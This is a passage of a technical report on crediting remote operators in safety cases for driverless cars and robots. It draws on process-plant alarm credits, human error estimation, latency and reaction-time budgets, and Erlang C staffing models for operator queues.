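   - The operator recognizes people whom the software has missed.
4. The car's own detection can still block a restart that the operator has approved.
5. The first four claims remain true in service.

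The following table applies the general requirements of the two standards to these claims. The specific tests are illustrations.

| Claim | Evidence under UL 4600 | Evidence under ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car waits | Tests of its response to remote commands, including late and missing ones | A search for gaps in the specification, such as a reboot that cancels the wait |
| 2. The operator can see | A list of the cameras and screens, with evidence that they suit the task | Tests under triggering conditions, such as glare or a person crouching at the bumper |
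| 3. The operator refuses | In a non-driving role, a description of the contribution and objective evidence of ability; in a driving role, outside the scope | Analysis of foreseeable misuse, such as approving without looking, and trial results to compare with the acceptance criterion |
| 4. The car can block a restart | Tests of detection with inaccurate and incomplete sensor data | Tests in known scenarios and a search for unknown ones |
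| 5. The claims stay true | Field data and metrics over the vehicle's life | Monitoring in operation and a process for resolving problems |

If a broken component could release the brakes, ISO 26262 would also apply to the first claim. Under ISO/TS 5083, the second and third claims would include external assumptions for the company to confirm.

Most of the credit depends on the third claim, and average performance is poor evidence for it. Suppose a person is in the car's path in 50 of 10,000 stops, and the software misses 10 of them. Without an operator, there are 10 unsafe restarts. An operator who recognizes 90% of the people the software misses would cut that to one. But the software probably missed the crouching passenger because the cameras had a poor view, and the operator looks through the same cameras. If the operator recognizes only 40% of the missed people, six unsafe restarts remain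 instead of one.

The fourth claim matters just as much because, if an operator's approval overrode the car's own detection, the operator would also have to recognize the 40 people the software had detected. Missing 10% of them would add 4 unsafe restarts to the 6, for a total of 10, the same as with no operator.

A company could supply evidence in every row of the table and still have an operator who does not reduce risk. UL says its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. The independent assessor mainly checks that each claim has traceable evidence. According to Koopman's account of UL 4600, technical questions, such as whether a 40% recognition rate is good enough, belong to a self-assessment that draws on expertise within the development team.

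## How do process plants credit an operator's response to an alarm?

The road-vehicle standards give no usual figure for crediting remote staff, but chemical plants and refineries have one for control room operators. If an alarm and the person who answers it meet certain conditions, a plant may assume that they fail one time in ten, but normally not less often. Control room operators are similar to remote operators because both learn about problems from instruments and often act on them from a distance.

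### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers usually apply this figure in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified risk calculation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, set out the method in a 2001 book. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2016) describes it in an annex to IEC 61511, its standard for automatic safety systems in process plants.

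A LOPA covers one accident scenario at a time. It starts with the initiating event frequency, which is how often per year something goes wrong that would cause harm if nothing stopped it. The engineers then list the independent protection layers, meaning safeguards that work regardless of what caused the hazard and whether other safeguards failed. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. With $f_0$ for the initiating event frequency, the frequency of harm is

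$$f = f_0 \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \dots$$

Suppose the control loop that regulates the pressure in a vessel fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm sounds, and an operator closes the feed valve. The alarm and the operator's response together have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. If they fail, a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 releases the pressure. The vessel ruptures only if the control loop, the operator's response and the relief valve all fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company's target is 0.0001 a year, the vessel just meets it.

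Now suppose the alarm and the control loop use the same pressure sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the control loop keeps feeding the vessel and the alarm doesn't sound, so the operator's response gets no credit. The frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times the target. This is slightly pessimistic, because a stuck valve could also cause the control failure, and then the alarm would still work. But even if the sensor caused only half of the failures, the frequency would be 0.00055 a year, more than five times the target.

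The operator layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) covers the whole intervention chain, from the sensor to the valve. The hypothetical delivery-robot operator with a success rate of 0.87 has a PFD of 0.13. That operator would get no credit under the plant rules, which require a PFD of 0.1 or lower.

### The conditions for credit

Bridges, Dowell and Massello, who are process safety consultants, restate the conditions in the 2015 CCPS guidelines and add their own practical rules in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (2026).

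Independence is the strictest condition. No single failure may disable both the alarm and another protection layer, and each layer includes every part it needs, even the pipes that connect a sensor to the process. In one example, a plant draws liquid from several storage spheres, and an operator has to switch spheres before one runs low. The ordinary level alarm earns no credit, because the operator was already relying on it when the problem arose. A separate pair of level sensors, which leaves the operator more than an hour to respond, can earn credit if operators have written instructions and practice the response every year.

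The rule also applies to people. A plant may not assume that an operator whose mistake started the event will correct it, because the cause of the mistake, such as fatigue or missing knowledge, may still be present. According to training slides from Purdue University, a plant should also not credit the operator more than once, so two alarms that reach the same person do not count as two layers.

The alarm also has to be clear, and the operator needs to know what to do. ISA-18.2, the US standard for managing alarms, treats an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so a message that nobody has to act on should not be an alarm. Bridges and colleagues recommend a troubleshooting guide for each credited alarm. The guide covers immediate action, checking whether the alarm is real, finding the cause, and fixing or bypassing the problem. The response cannot count in a LOPA if the operator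 would have to diagnose an unforeseen fault.

The time condition is that the operator must be able to respond within the available time, which runs from the moment the reading crosses the alarm limit to the point where no action can prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues call for more than 5 minutes for a response from the control room and more than 10 minutes for one that involves work out in the plant. The Purdue slides give about 20 minutes. The time needed is the sum of the times for detection, decision and action. If the operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 10 to decide and 6 to act, the total is 17 minutes, which is acceptable if the vessel takes 20 minutes to reach the point of no return. If a larger pump cuts this to 12 minutes, the same response can no longer be credited.

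Finally, the plant has to train and test everyone who might answer the alarm, including those who cover for illness and vacations. Bridges and colleagues argue that a procedure and a training program are not enough to justify a PFD of 0.1. They prefer evidence from drills, in which a supervisor hands an operator a card describing an alarm and times the response. Three companies, in the USA, Canada and Malaysia, ran 98 such drills covering 12 alarm responses. Every operator responded correctly within the time limit. Average response times were 2 to 7 minutes, and the limits were 10 to 30 minutes.

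These results are encouraging but limited. The card replaced the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice an alarm. Four of the responses had only five drills each, and operators who failed 20% of the time would still pass five in a row about a third of the time. The companies argue that results for similar responses can be pooled, which makes the evidence much stronger. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real event, but this has no effect when the observed rate is zero.

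### Why the credit usually stops at 0.1

The main guidance documents agree on most of these conditions but differ in how they limit the risk reduction a company may claim. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008) reproduces the IEC's 2003 guidance on applying IEC 61511. Under this guidance, a company may claim up to a tenfold reduction in risk from an operator's response without following the whole standard, if it documents the response, allows enough time and trains the operator. The alarm's sensor must not belong to the automatic safety system, or to a control loop whose failure would require that system to act. For a larger reduction, the company has to design the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses according to IEC 61511.

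According to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety engineering firm, clause 9.3 of the standard also caps the risk reduction from an ordinary control system, such as the one that displays the alarm, at a factor of 10.

ISA-18.2 gives no probability of failure on demand (PFD), but it provides for a class of important alarms with stricter training and testing requirements. EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from a British-based association of equipment users, permits claims between 0.1 and 0.01 only for alarms that the plant treats as safety-related equipment, and it advises against any claim below 0.01 for a human response. The CCPS method normally uses 0.1. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* (Stack and Delanoy, 2010) describes a tool for testing whether an alarm response deserves a single credit of 0.1, but the tool does not cover two credits (0.01).

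The ceiling is close to the best that people achieve. Bridges and colleagues put the lower limit for errors in diagnosing and answering a critical alarm at about 1 in 10 "or a little better", and plants reach it only by controlling conditions such as fatigue, procedures and screen design very well. The 95% success rate assumed earlier for the robot stuck in the crossing is a PFD of 0.05. A company claiming that rate would give someone with a few seconds to act twice the credit that plants normally give a trained operator with many minutes.

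### How analysts estimate human error

When a plant has no drill data, analysts can estimate the probability of operator error. One of the oldest methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the US nuclear regulator in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or selecting a switch, and looks up an error probability for each one in tables. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, and for the chance that one error makes the next more likely.

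THERP estimates the chance of a correct diagnosis mainly from the time available. According to Bridges and colleagues, the 1983 edition gives a nuclear control room crew a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if it has at least 10 minutes, and 99% if it has 40. They therefore normally allow 10 minutes for a decision, or 5 if the alarm needs little or no diagnosis.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker. The analyst chooses one of nine general task types, each with a nominal error probability, and then raises that probability for conditions that make errors more likely. With $G$ for the nominal value, the human error probability (HEP) is

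$$\text{HEP} = G \times \prod_j \left[(E_j-1)P_j+1\right]$$

$E_j$ is the largest multiplier for condition $j$, and $P_j$ is the analyst's judgment, between 0 and 1, of how fully the condition applies. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives an error probability of 0.16 for a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill. Time pressure can multiply this by up to 11, giving 1.76, which the analyst treats as certain failure. If the analyst judges time pressure to be 40% of the worst case, the multiplier is 5 and the error probability is 0.8. At 10%, it is 0.32. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a judgment that two competent analysts could make differently. Even without time pressure, an error probability of 0.16 would be too high for a LOPA credit.

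The multipliers are also uncertain. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched some 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found no new evidence either way. They added two conditions that matter in any control room. Distraction multiplies errors by up to 4, and errors are about 2.4 times as likely at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m. Bell and Williams are confident that the conditions affect performance but less certain how much.

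Bridges and colleagues use a third method, based largely on SPAR-H, which the US nuclear regulator published in 2005. They begin with an error rate of 0.0008 and multiply it by factors for working conditions and for practice. The practice factor depends on $n$, the number of times a year that the operator answers or rehearses the alarm:

$$\left(\frac{250}{n}\right)^{0.6} + 0.4\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2$$

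For one rehearsal a year, the factor is about 27, which raises the error rate to 0.022. High stress and the slight fatigue that is normal in the industry each double the rate, bringing it to 0.088. The following table shows how the result changes with the time available.

| Time available to the operator | Multiplier | PFD | Credit in a LOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than twice the time expected, and over 20 minutes | 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.044 to 0.009 | 0.1 |
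| The time expected | 1 | 0.088 | 0.1 |
| About two-thirds of the time expected | 10 | 0.88 | None |
| Too little to finish | Certain failure | 1 | None |

More practice does not make up for too little time. With four rehearsals a year, the PFD in the third row would still be about 0.38.

The last term in the practice formula raises the error rate for responses an operator repeats very often, presumably because attention fades. For a remote worker who answers 100 similar requests a day on 200 days a year, the formula gives a PFD of about 0.13 before any allowance for stress or fatigue, which is too high for the response to be credited. Bridges and colleagues designed the formula for plant alarms, so the figure may not apply to remote assistance, but it is a reason to doubt that experience with routine requests makes someone reliable in a rare emergency.

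None of these methods measures how a particular team performs. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) warns that companies often use human error probabilities without sufficient justification, and that without data from the actual setting the result is only a best estimate. It says the main benefit is often a better understanding of the task. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, later developed the IDHEAS method, partly to reduce differences between analysts and to deal with uncertainty about time.

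### Milford Haven, 1994

A LOPA assumes that the operator is free to answer the alarm. This assumption failed at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. A morning lightning storm disturbed several parts of the refinery. Over the next five hours, staff tried to keep the plant running while liquid hydrocarbons flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The liquid escaped through the flare system, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons formed a cloud that exploded. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds.

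Bridges and colleagues allow at least 5 minutes per decision. At that rate, two operators working separately could have dealt with four alarms in those 11 minutes. EEMUA 191, published five years later, treats up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset as manageable and more than 100 as excessive.

More time alone might not have prevented the explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the excessive number of alarms among several failures. The control system showed the valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no overview of the process. HSE also criticizes the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

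The Milford Haven accident predates the CCPS book on LOPA, but a credit of 0.1 would not have been accurate for these operators. The storm both created the need for a correct response and made that response much less likely. A LOPA that treated each alarm separately would not have accounted for this.

### The same conditions in a robot fleet

The plant rules do not cover robots or driverless cars, but they are useful for testing a claim that remote staff lower risk. The table applies them to a fleet of sidewalk robots whose remote operators are supposed to prevent collisions at crossings.

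| Condition in a plant | What it would mean for the fleet | How hard is it to meet? |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm does not depend on the sensor that failed | The operator needs a view that still works when the robot's own perception fails | Hard, because both usually rely on the same cameras |
| Every part of the layer works, including its connections | The video and command links have to work in the places where robots get stuck | Hard on public mobile networks |
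| A clear alarm reaches a staffed desk | The robot has to recognize its own problem and send a request | Hard if the robot misreads the scene with confidence; easier if it is simply stuck |
| The operator has a defined action | Written instructions cover cases such as backing out of a blocked crossing | Manageable for common cases; hard for scenes that nobody foresaw |
| The operator has several minutes | The robot has to stay safe until the operator has looked, decided and acted | Very hard in moving traffic; manageable if the robot is waiting in a safe place |
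| Someone is free to respond | Staffing has to cover surges, such as many robots asking for help in the same storm | Hard, because operators share their time among robots |
| The person who caused the event is not the one credited with correcting it | A different operator has to catch a wrong command | Hard if the first operator keeps control of the robot |
| All operators receive training, including backups | The same training covers night shifts and outside vendors | Manageable, but costly if staff change often |
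| Drills show that the response works | Supervisors stage emergencies without warning and record failures | Manageable in simulation; hard to reproduce the stress and surprise of a real emergency |
| The plant credits the operator only once | A remote assistant and a remote supervisor who share a link and a control room count as one layer | Easy, if the company counts honestly |

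## Which hazards can a remote operator stop in time?

Safety engineers at process plants credit an operator's response only if it can be completed before the accident would happen, and they usually want several minutes to spare. In traffic, a remote operator may have only a second or two. Remote operators can therefore stop a hazard in time mainly when the machine is stationary and stays that way until someone responds. Once the machine is moving toward a person, the operator will usually be too late, and network delay is only a small part of the reason.

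### The time budget

The clock starts when the hazard appears, whether or not the machine has recognized it. Nine steps then take time:

1. The cameras capture the scene.
2. A computer on the machine compresses the video.
3. The mobile network carries the video to the control room. Engineers call this direction the uplink.
4. The operator's computer decodes the video and displays it.
5. The operator notices that something is wrong.
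6. The operator works out where everything is and what is about to happen.
7. The operator decides what to do and gives a command.
8. The network carries the command back to the machine over the downlink.
9. The machine brakes to a stop.

Steps 1 to 4 and step 8 make up the latency, and steps 5 to 7 depend on the person. With $t_L$ for the latency in both directions, $t_H$ for the time the person needs, $v$ for the speed and $a$ for the rate of braking, the machine travels this far before it stops:

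$$d = v\,(t_L + t_H) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table assumes a round-trip delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road, at 7 meters per second squared. The operator times of 3 and 12 seconds come from studies of drivers, described below. If every operator is busy, the wait for one adds to these times.

| Speed | Distance during the 0.5 s round trip | With 3 s more for the person | With 12 s more for the person | Further distance to brake |
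|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 1.1 m | 7.8 m | 28 m | 0.4 m |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 47 m | 168 m | 13 m |
| 65 mph | 14.5 m | 102 m | 363 m | 60 m |

Even a sidewalk robot moving at 5 mph would cross about two traffic lanes before an operator who needed 3 seconds could stop it. Cutting the round-trip delay from 0.5 to 0.25 seconds would shorten that distance by about half a meter.

A remote driver who is already watching the road can react faster. Amit Rosenzweig, whose company Ottopia sells remote-operation technology, estimates that a driver in the car takes about 0.7 seconds to press the brake after recognizing an obstacle. If a child runs into the road 25 meters ahead of a car traveling at 30 mph, a driver in the seat stops after about 22 meters. A remote driver with the same reaction time and a half-second round trip needs 29 meters, so the car hits the child at about 17 mph. At 25 mph,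 the remote driver would also stop in about 22 meters. Driving slower can therefore make up for latency, at least when the remote driver is already paying attention.

Rosenzweig concludes that the vehicle must do the emergency braking itself, whatever the remote person is doing. His company sells such a system, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

### Experiments on remote driving under delay

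Researchers have mostly tried to find how much latency a remote driver can tolerate. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) reports published limits from 170 to 500 milliseconds, with the higher limit applying to simple tasks at low speed. Continuous driving seems to be impossible above 700 milliseconds.

In an influential early experiment in 2019, Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive in a simulator with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that the 150-millisecond delay made no significant difference. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse, particularly when steering between pylons, but they often coped in simpler or slower scenarios. The 300-millisecond limit that politicians and engineers now quote is partly based on this experiment, which tested remote driving,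 not remote advice.

In three of four later experiments that Jernberg and Andersson report, 114 people drove simulators through a town and along faster country roads, with a minimum latency of 74 or 89 milliseconds and a maximum of 289. Each environment contained five hazards, such as a child running out from behind a bus. The researchers did not tell 88 participants that the latency changed, and only three of those mentioned a delay. The others put any difference down to tiredness, practice or stiff controls, yet they adapted their driving as much as the people who knew. Jernberg and Andersson judge the driving "good enough" at these latencies.

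That result is less reassuring for sudden hazards, because people drove the same course several times and learned where the hazards were. One participant braked everywhere a car had appeared before. The finding that people rarely notice extra delay also means that the equipment has to measure the delay, because a company can't rely on its operators to report a slow link.

In the fourth experiment, 18 people drove a real vehicle on a test track from a desk 36 kilometers away. The round-trip delay was 155, 295 or 495 milliseconds. Most of them noticed that something had changed at the longest delay, and some found the steering more sensitive and the driving more tiring. The tasks were following a line, a slalom and two kinds of parking. There were no other road users, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could avoid hitting one.

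Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested situations closer to those in which an automated car would need help. Their simulated route included a construction site, rolling obstacles, unexpected pedestrians and a faulty railroad crossing. Twenty-five people drove it with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay and with two levels of video quality. The equipment already took about 413 milliseconds to show the effect of a steering movement, so the total delay was roughly 500 or 700 milliseconds. Comparing latency figures without checking what each one includes can therefore be misleading.

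With 300 milliseconds of added delay and the better video, the average speed was practically the same as under the best conditions. But at the lower video quality, the crash rate with 300 milliseconds was about 2.3 times the rate with 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.6, so the result is compatible with anything from a modest fall in crashes to a sevenfold rise. An experiment with 25 people is too small to provide the crash rates needed for a safety case. A company that relied on average speed as evidence could miss a real increase in crashes.

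The vehicle can add as much delay as the network. Among these studies, only *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) recommends a speed for a real system.

In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, the car's steering could respond up to 750 milliseconds after the operator turned the wheel, largely because of the car's control system and mechanics. The researchers considered the car safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph), based on roughly four minutes of recorded driving.

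Variation in the delay may matter as well as its length. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people coped better with a small, steady delay than with one that kept changing. The results of Neumeier's simulator experiment did not consistently support this, so a company would have to test its operators with the variation in its own network.

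### How long a person needs to understand the scene

These experiments began with a person already driving. A remote assistant usually starts with a blank screen or another vehicle's video, so the sixth step of the budget takes much longer.

Most of the evidence comes from people sitting in a car that asks them to take over. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reviews studies with results from about 3 to 20 seconds, depending on what the researchers measured:

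- Drivers on real roads took back control after about 3 seconds on average.
- People who had been busy with something like a tablet needed 5 to 8 seconds.
- Drivers in simulators took about 12 seconds to feel secure enough to resume driving.
- People who watched a traffic video needed 7 to 20 seconds before they could reproduce the positions of the cars, and 20 or more to judge their relative speeds.

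The department also commissioned a simulator study of 97 people, who read, played Tetris or pretended to eat popcorn until the car asked them to drive. The study was based on an automated lane-keeping system that gives people 10 seconds to take over, but some took longer. People using phones often took over quickly but kept using the phone, so a fast response did not show that they understood what was happening on the road. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors after the request.

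People tend to understand a situation better when they have more warning. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compares studies in which people reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning, most safely with 7, and with the best awareness with 16 to 30. Real cars may give far less. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane. If signals took half a second to reach a remote operator and return, even an operator who reacted instantly would get a command to the car only as it crossed the line.

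Remote operators probably need longer to respond than people in the car. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, points out that they often join without knowing what has just happened and see the scene only through degraded video. Extra information does not necessarily help. In one of her experiments, people understood driving videos less well when a rear view was added to the front view. In another, people who watched 360-degree videos through a headset made faster and more accurate decisions than people who watched them on a monitor.

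Remote staff sit at a desk and answering requests is their job, which gives them an advantage over the people in the UK study, who had to put down a magazine or cap a pen. The figures for drivers are therefore a rough guide, and a company that claims a response time has to measure it with its own staff and screens.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies in his investigation for the average and worst-case latency between their vehicles and their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, includes their answers, but not all of the companies gave figures.

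| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Did not provide one | Did not provide one |
| Tesla | Did not provide one | Did not provide one |

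If latency is the same in both directions, the round trip for Waymo's overseas staff takes half a second, the figure used in the budget above. May Mobility's worst case would take a full second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 13 meters. The senator's report does not explain how the companies measured latency. The ranking of companies by latency is uncertain because one may have counted only the network while another included video compression and display.

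Tesla's refusal matters most because the company told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, and latency affects how well they can do this. At that speed, a remote driver with a half-second round trip and normal reactions would need about 7 meters to stop, which is manageable on an empty street but not beside a crowd.

The other companies described their staff as advisers. The senator's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for advice, and the 300-millisecond result from remote driving does not establish one. A stopped car does not move while it waits for an answer. An assistant who takes 10 seconds to answer adds far more delay than the extra 100 milliseconds of latency in reaching Waymo's overseas staff.

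The scene can change while the car waits. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 14 meters in those 10 seconds, enough to cross the road. The assistant has to keep watching until giving approval, and the car has to check the path again before it moves. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on outdated video if the guidance conflicted with reality. That protects people only if the car can perceive the conflict, and the car may have asked for help because it could not perceive the scene properly.

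The senator's office asks whether high latency contributed to the remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo gives 150 milliseconds as the usual latency for US staff. Unless the link was much slower than usual, latency could explain the error only if the bus's signals changed within those 150 milliseconds. The agent more likely misunderstood the scene.

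Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced legislation that would include a latency standard. A latency limit would help with remote driving, but latency is the smaller part of the time that remote advice takes, so a company could meet the limit and still take 30 seconds to answer.

### When the link drops

The vehicle and the control room can detect a failed link only from the absence of messages. The two ends therefore exchange messages at short, fixed intervals, and the vehicle treats the link as lost when none has arrived for a set time, called the timeout.

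A longer timeout lets a remotely driven car travel farther with nobody in control, 13 meters for each extra second at 30 mph, but a short one makes the car react to every brief gap in coverage. Such gaps are likely to be common. Neumeier, Facchi and colleagues (2019) measured mobile networks over about 5,200 kilometers of driving and concluded that remote driving could work, but that the networks varied too much for people to use it at all times.

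A slow link can be as dangerous as a dead one, because a delayed or frozen picture can show an empty road after something has entered it. If every video frame carries its capture time, the operator's screen can show how old the frame is, and the vehicle can reject a command based on an old one. Several companies told the senator that their vehicles often seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road, when they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. This covers excessive delay as well as complete loss of the link.

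The automatic response has to suit the traffic. Braking hard in the lane can cause a rear-end collision, as in the lost-connection example under ISO 21448. An automated car can look for a safer place to stop, but a car without an ADS loses its only driver when the connection drops, so it needs some simpler onboard function. This is easier at low speed, because a car braking hard from 10 mph stops in about 1.4 meters. A drone has to hover, land or fly back instead.

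The vehicle's response to link loss must be safe without the remote operator, who cannot intervene once the link is down. If the safety case relied on the operator to stop the vehicle safely after link loss, the probability of failure on demand would be 1. The company can credit its operators only for demands that arise while the link works, and it must show separately that the vehicle is safe enough when the link fails.

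### Hazards that wait and hazards that do not

The time budget divides hazards according to whether the danger grows while the operator is thinking.

| Hazard | Time available | What a remote operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stopped vehicle is about to restart with someone in front of it | As long as the vehicle waits | Refuse the restart |
| A vehicle is about to move after a crash | As long as the vehicle waits | Keep it still until someone has found out where everybody is |
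| A vehicle blocks a road | Seconds to minutes, depending on the traffic | Shorten the blockage, but not prevent a collision in the first few seconds |
| A person steps in front of a moving vehicle | Often 1 or 2 seconds | Almost nothing |
| A walking robot loses its balance | About 1 second | Nothing once the fall has begun |
| A robot arm traps someone's hand | Often less than 1 second | Nothing before contact, though the operator may be able to release the hand |

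The case for credit is strongest for the first two hazards, provided that the vehicle does wait. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only Waymo's Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. Restricting this power to one team is sensible if the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe, but in a fast lane every second spent reaching the right person adds risk.

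A blocked road is harder to classify, because a slow hazard can turn into a fast one. The faulty railroad crossing in the simulator study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues opened for 20 seconds and closed for 10. An operator who began looking when the gate opened and needed 12 seconds to understand the scene would have 8 seconds left to get the car across. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Human-Autonomy Teams* that companies intend remote operators to help in situations that are not safety-critical, but real traffic may not give operators time to tell which situations those are.

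The same division applies to mobile robots. A delivery robot at the curb can wait for permission, but once it is in the road, the time budget for a moving vehicle applies. A remotely operated pallet truck in a warehouse moves slowly and can usually stop without endangering anyone, so its operator has more time. Mutzenich worked with five people who drove one and records that a pop-up message covered the view from the fork camera. While that view is blocked, the operator can't notice a foot beside the forks, however fast the link is.

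The kind of delay also matters when people operate machines through a headset. *Latency impact on Quality of Experience in a virtual reality simulator* reports that, in a simulated crane, delaying the headset picture by up to 30 milliseconds strongly affected people, while delaying the hand controls had a negative effect at 800 milliseconds. Some people stopped early because they felt ill. A single latency limit for all remote operation would not account for the difference between picture and control delays.

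A humanoid robot falls too quickly for a remote operator to intervene. If a rigid pole 1.7 meters tall starts to topple from a lean of 5 degrees, it hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds. A half-second signal round trip and a 0.7-second reaction take up all of that time. A real robot has joints and may catch itself, but only through its own controller. A remote stop could make matters worse, since a robot that needs its motors to balance will fall when they lose power. An operator can lower the risk before a fall starts, for example by keeping the robot away from a staircase with people on it.

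Crushing is similar. A robot arm moving at only 0.25 meters per second travels about 12 centimeters during the signal's round trip, and nearly 90 centimeters if the operator also takes 3 seconds to react. Force limits and sensors on the arm have to prevent the injury. If the arm keeps pressing after contact, an operator who is already watching may reduce the harm by opening the gripper, so a safety case could claim that the operator makes injuries somewhat less severe, but not that people get trapped less often.

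## How many robots can one remote operator cover?

An operator who is busy with one vehicle can't help another, however fast the link is. Companies and journalists usually describe staffing as a ratio, such as one operator for every 40 vehicles, but how long a vehicle waits also depends on how often vehicles request help, how long each request takes to handle, and whether many arrive at once.

### Requests, handling time and waiting

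Call centers decide how many people to put on the phones with a formula called Erlang C, which dates from 1917. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied it to remote operators. The request rate $\lambda$ is the number of vehicles multiplied by how often each one asks. Multiplying $\lambda$ by the average handling time gives the offered load $a$, which is the average number of operators busy at once. If $m$ operators are on duty and $m$ is greater than $a$, the chance that a request has to wait is

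$$P_C = \frac{\dfrac{a^m}{m!}\cdot\dfrac{m}{m-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\dfrac{a^i}{i!}+\dfrac{a^m}{m!}\cdot\dfrac{m}{m-a}}$$

If $m$ is smaller than $a$, requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, and the queue keeps growing.

Take, for example, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles with 70 operators on duty. Each vehicle sends one request every two hours, and each request takes a minute to handle. The request rate and handling time are invented. The fleet sends 25 requests a minute, so the load is 25 and each operator is busy about 36% of the time. The table shows the results for other numbers of operators.

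| Operators on duty | Chance that a request waits | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 60 s |
| 30 | 25% | 12 s |
| 39 | 0.6% | 4 s |
| 54 | About 1 in 3 million | 2 s |
| 70 | Less than 1 in a trillion | 1 s |

In a big fleet, a few more operators make a large difference because requests largely average out. Goodall also found this in a hypothetical case where every car in the United States was automated. Tightening the allowed failure rate from one in 100 hours to one in a billion hours raised the number of operators by only 6.3%.

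Goodall also proposed that vehicles should need help and find no operator free no more often than human drivers become incapacitated. He estimated that rate at 2.3 times in 10 million hours, based on airline pilots' medical emergencies. If vehicles ask for help every two hours, no more than about one request in 2 million can wait, and 54 operators would meet that target. He treats every request as a failure of the automated system, which is stricter than necessary if most requests are routine.

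The formula also treats all operators as interchangeable, but Waymo matches each request only with someone certified for that type. Suppose 5 of the 70 operators handle the difficult requests, which create a load of 4. More than half of the difficult requests would have to wait, a minute on average, while most of the other 65 operators had nothing to do.

### Why averages mislead

Now suppose that something makes every vehicle request help six times as often, once every 20 minutes. The load rises to 150. The fleet sends 150 requests a minute, but the 70 operators can answer only 70, so the queue grows by about 80 a minute.

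The growth slows because a vehicle that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. With $S$ vehicles stopped, the others send $(3{,}000-S)/20$ requests a minute, which falls to 70 when $S$ reaches 1,600. About 630 vehicles would be stopped after 10 minutes and 1,500 after an hour. By then, each new request would wait more than 20 minutes. If the cause ended after that hour, the operators would need nearly another half hour to clear the queue.

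Doubling the staff to 140 would eventually hold the wait to about half a minute. Halving the number of requests would hold it to about 2 minutes without extra staff.

Erlang C does not account for this, because it assumes that requests are independent. Vehicles in a fleet run the same software on the same streets in the same weather, so whatever confuses one is likely to confuse many. All 70 operators would practically never be busy at once if requests were independent, but when requests are correlated, the chance of a long wait is roughly the chance of a storm, a blackout or a bad software update.

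Goodall tested an emergency in which a terrorist attack puts a million more automated vehicles on the road at the busiest hour. During the night shift, 57% of requests had to wait, but only for 8 seconds on average. He assumed that each vehicle would still request help at its usual rate, once every 397 hours. The harder case is a fleet of the same size in which every vehicle suddenly needs help more often.

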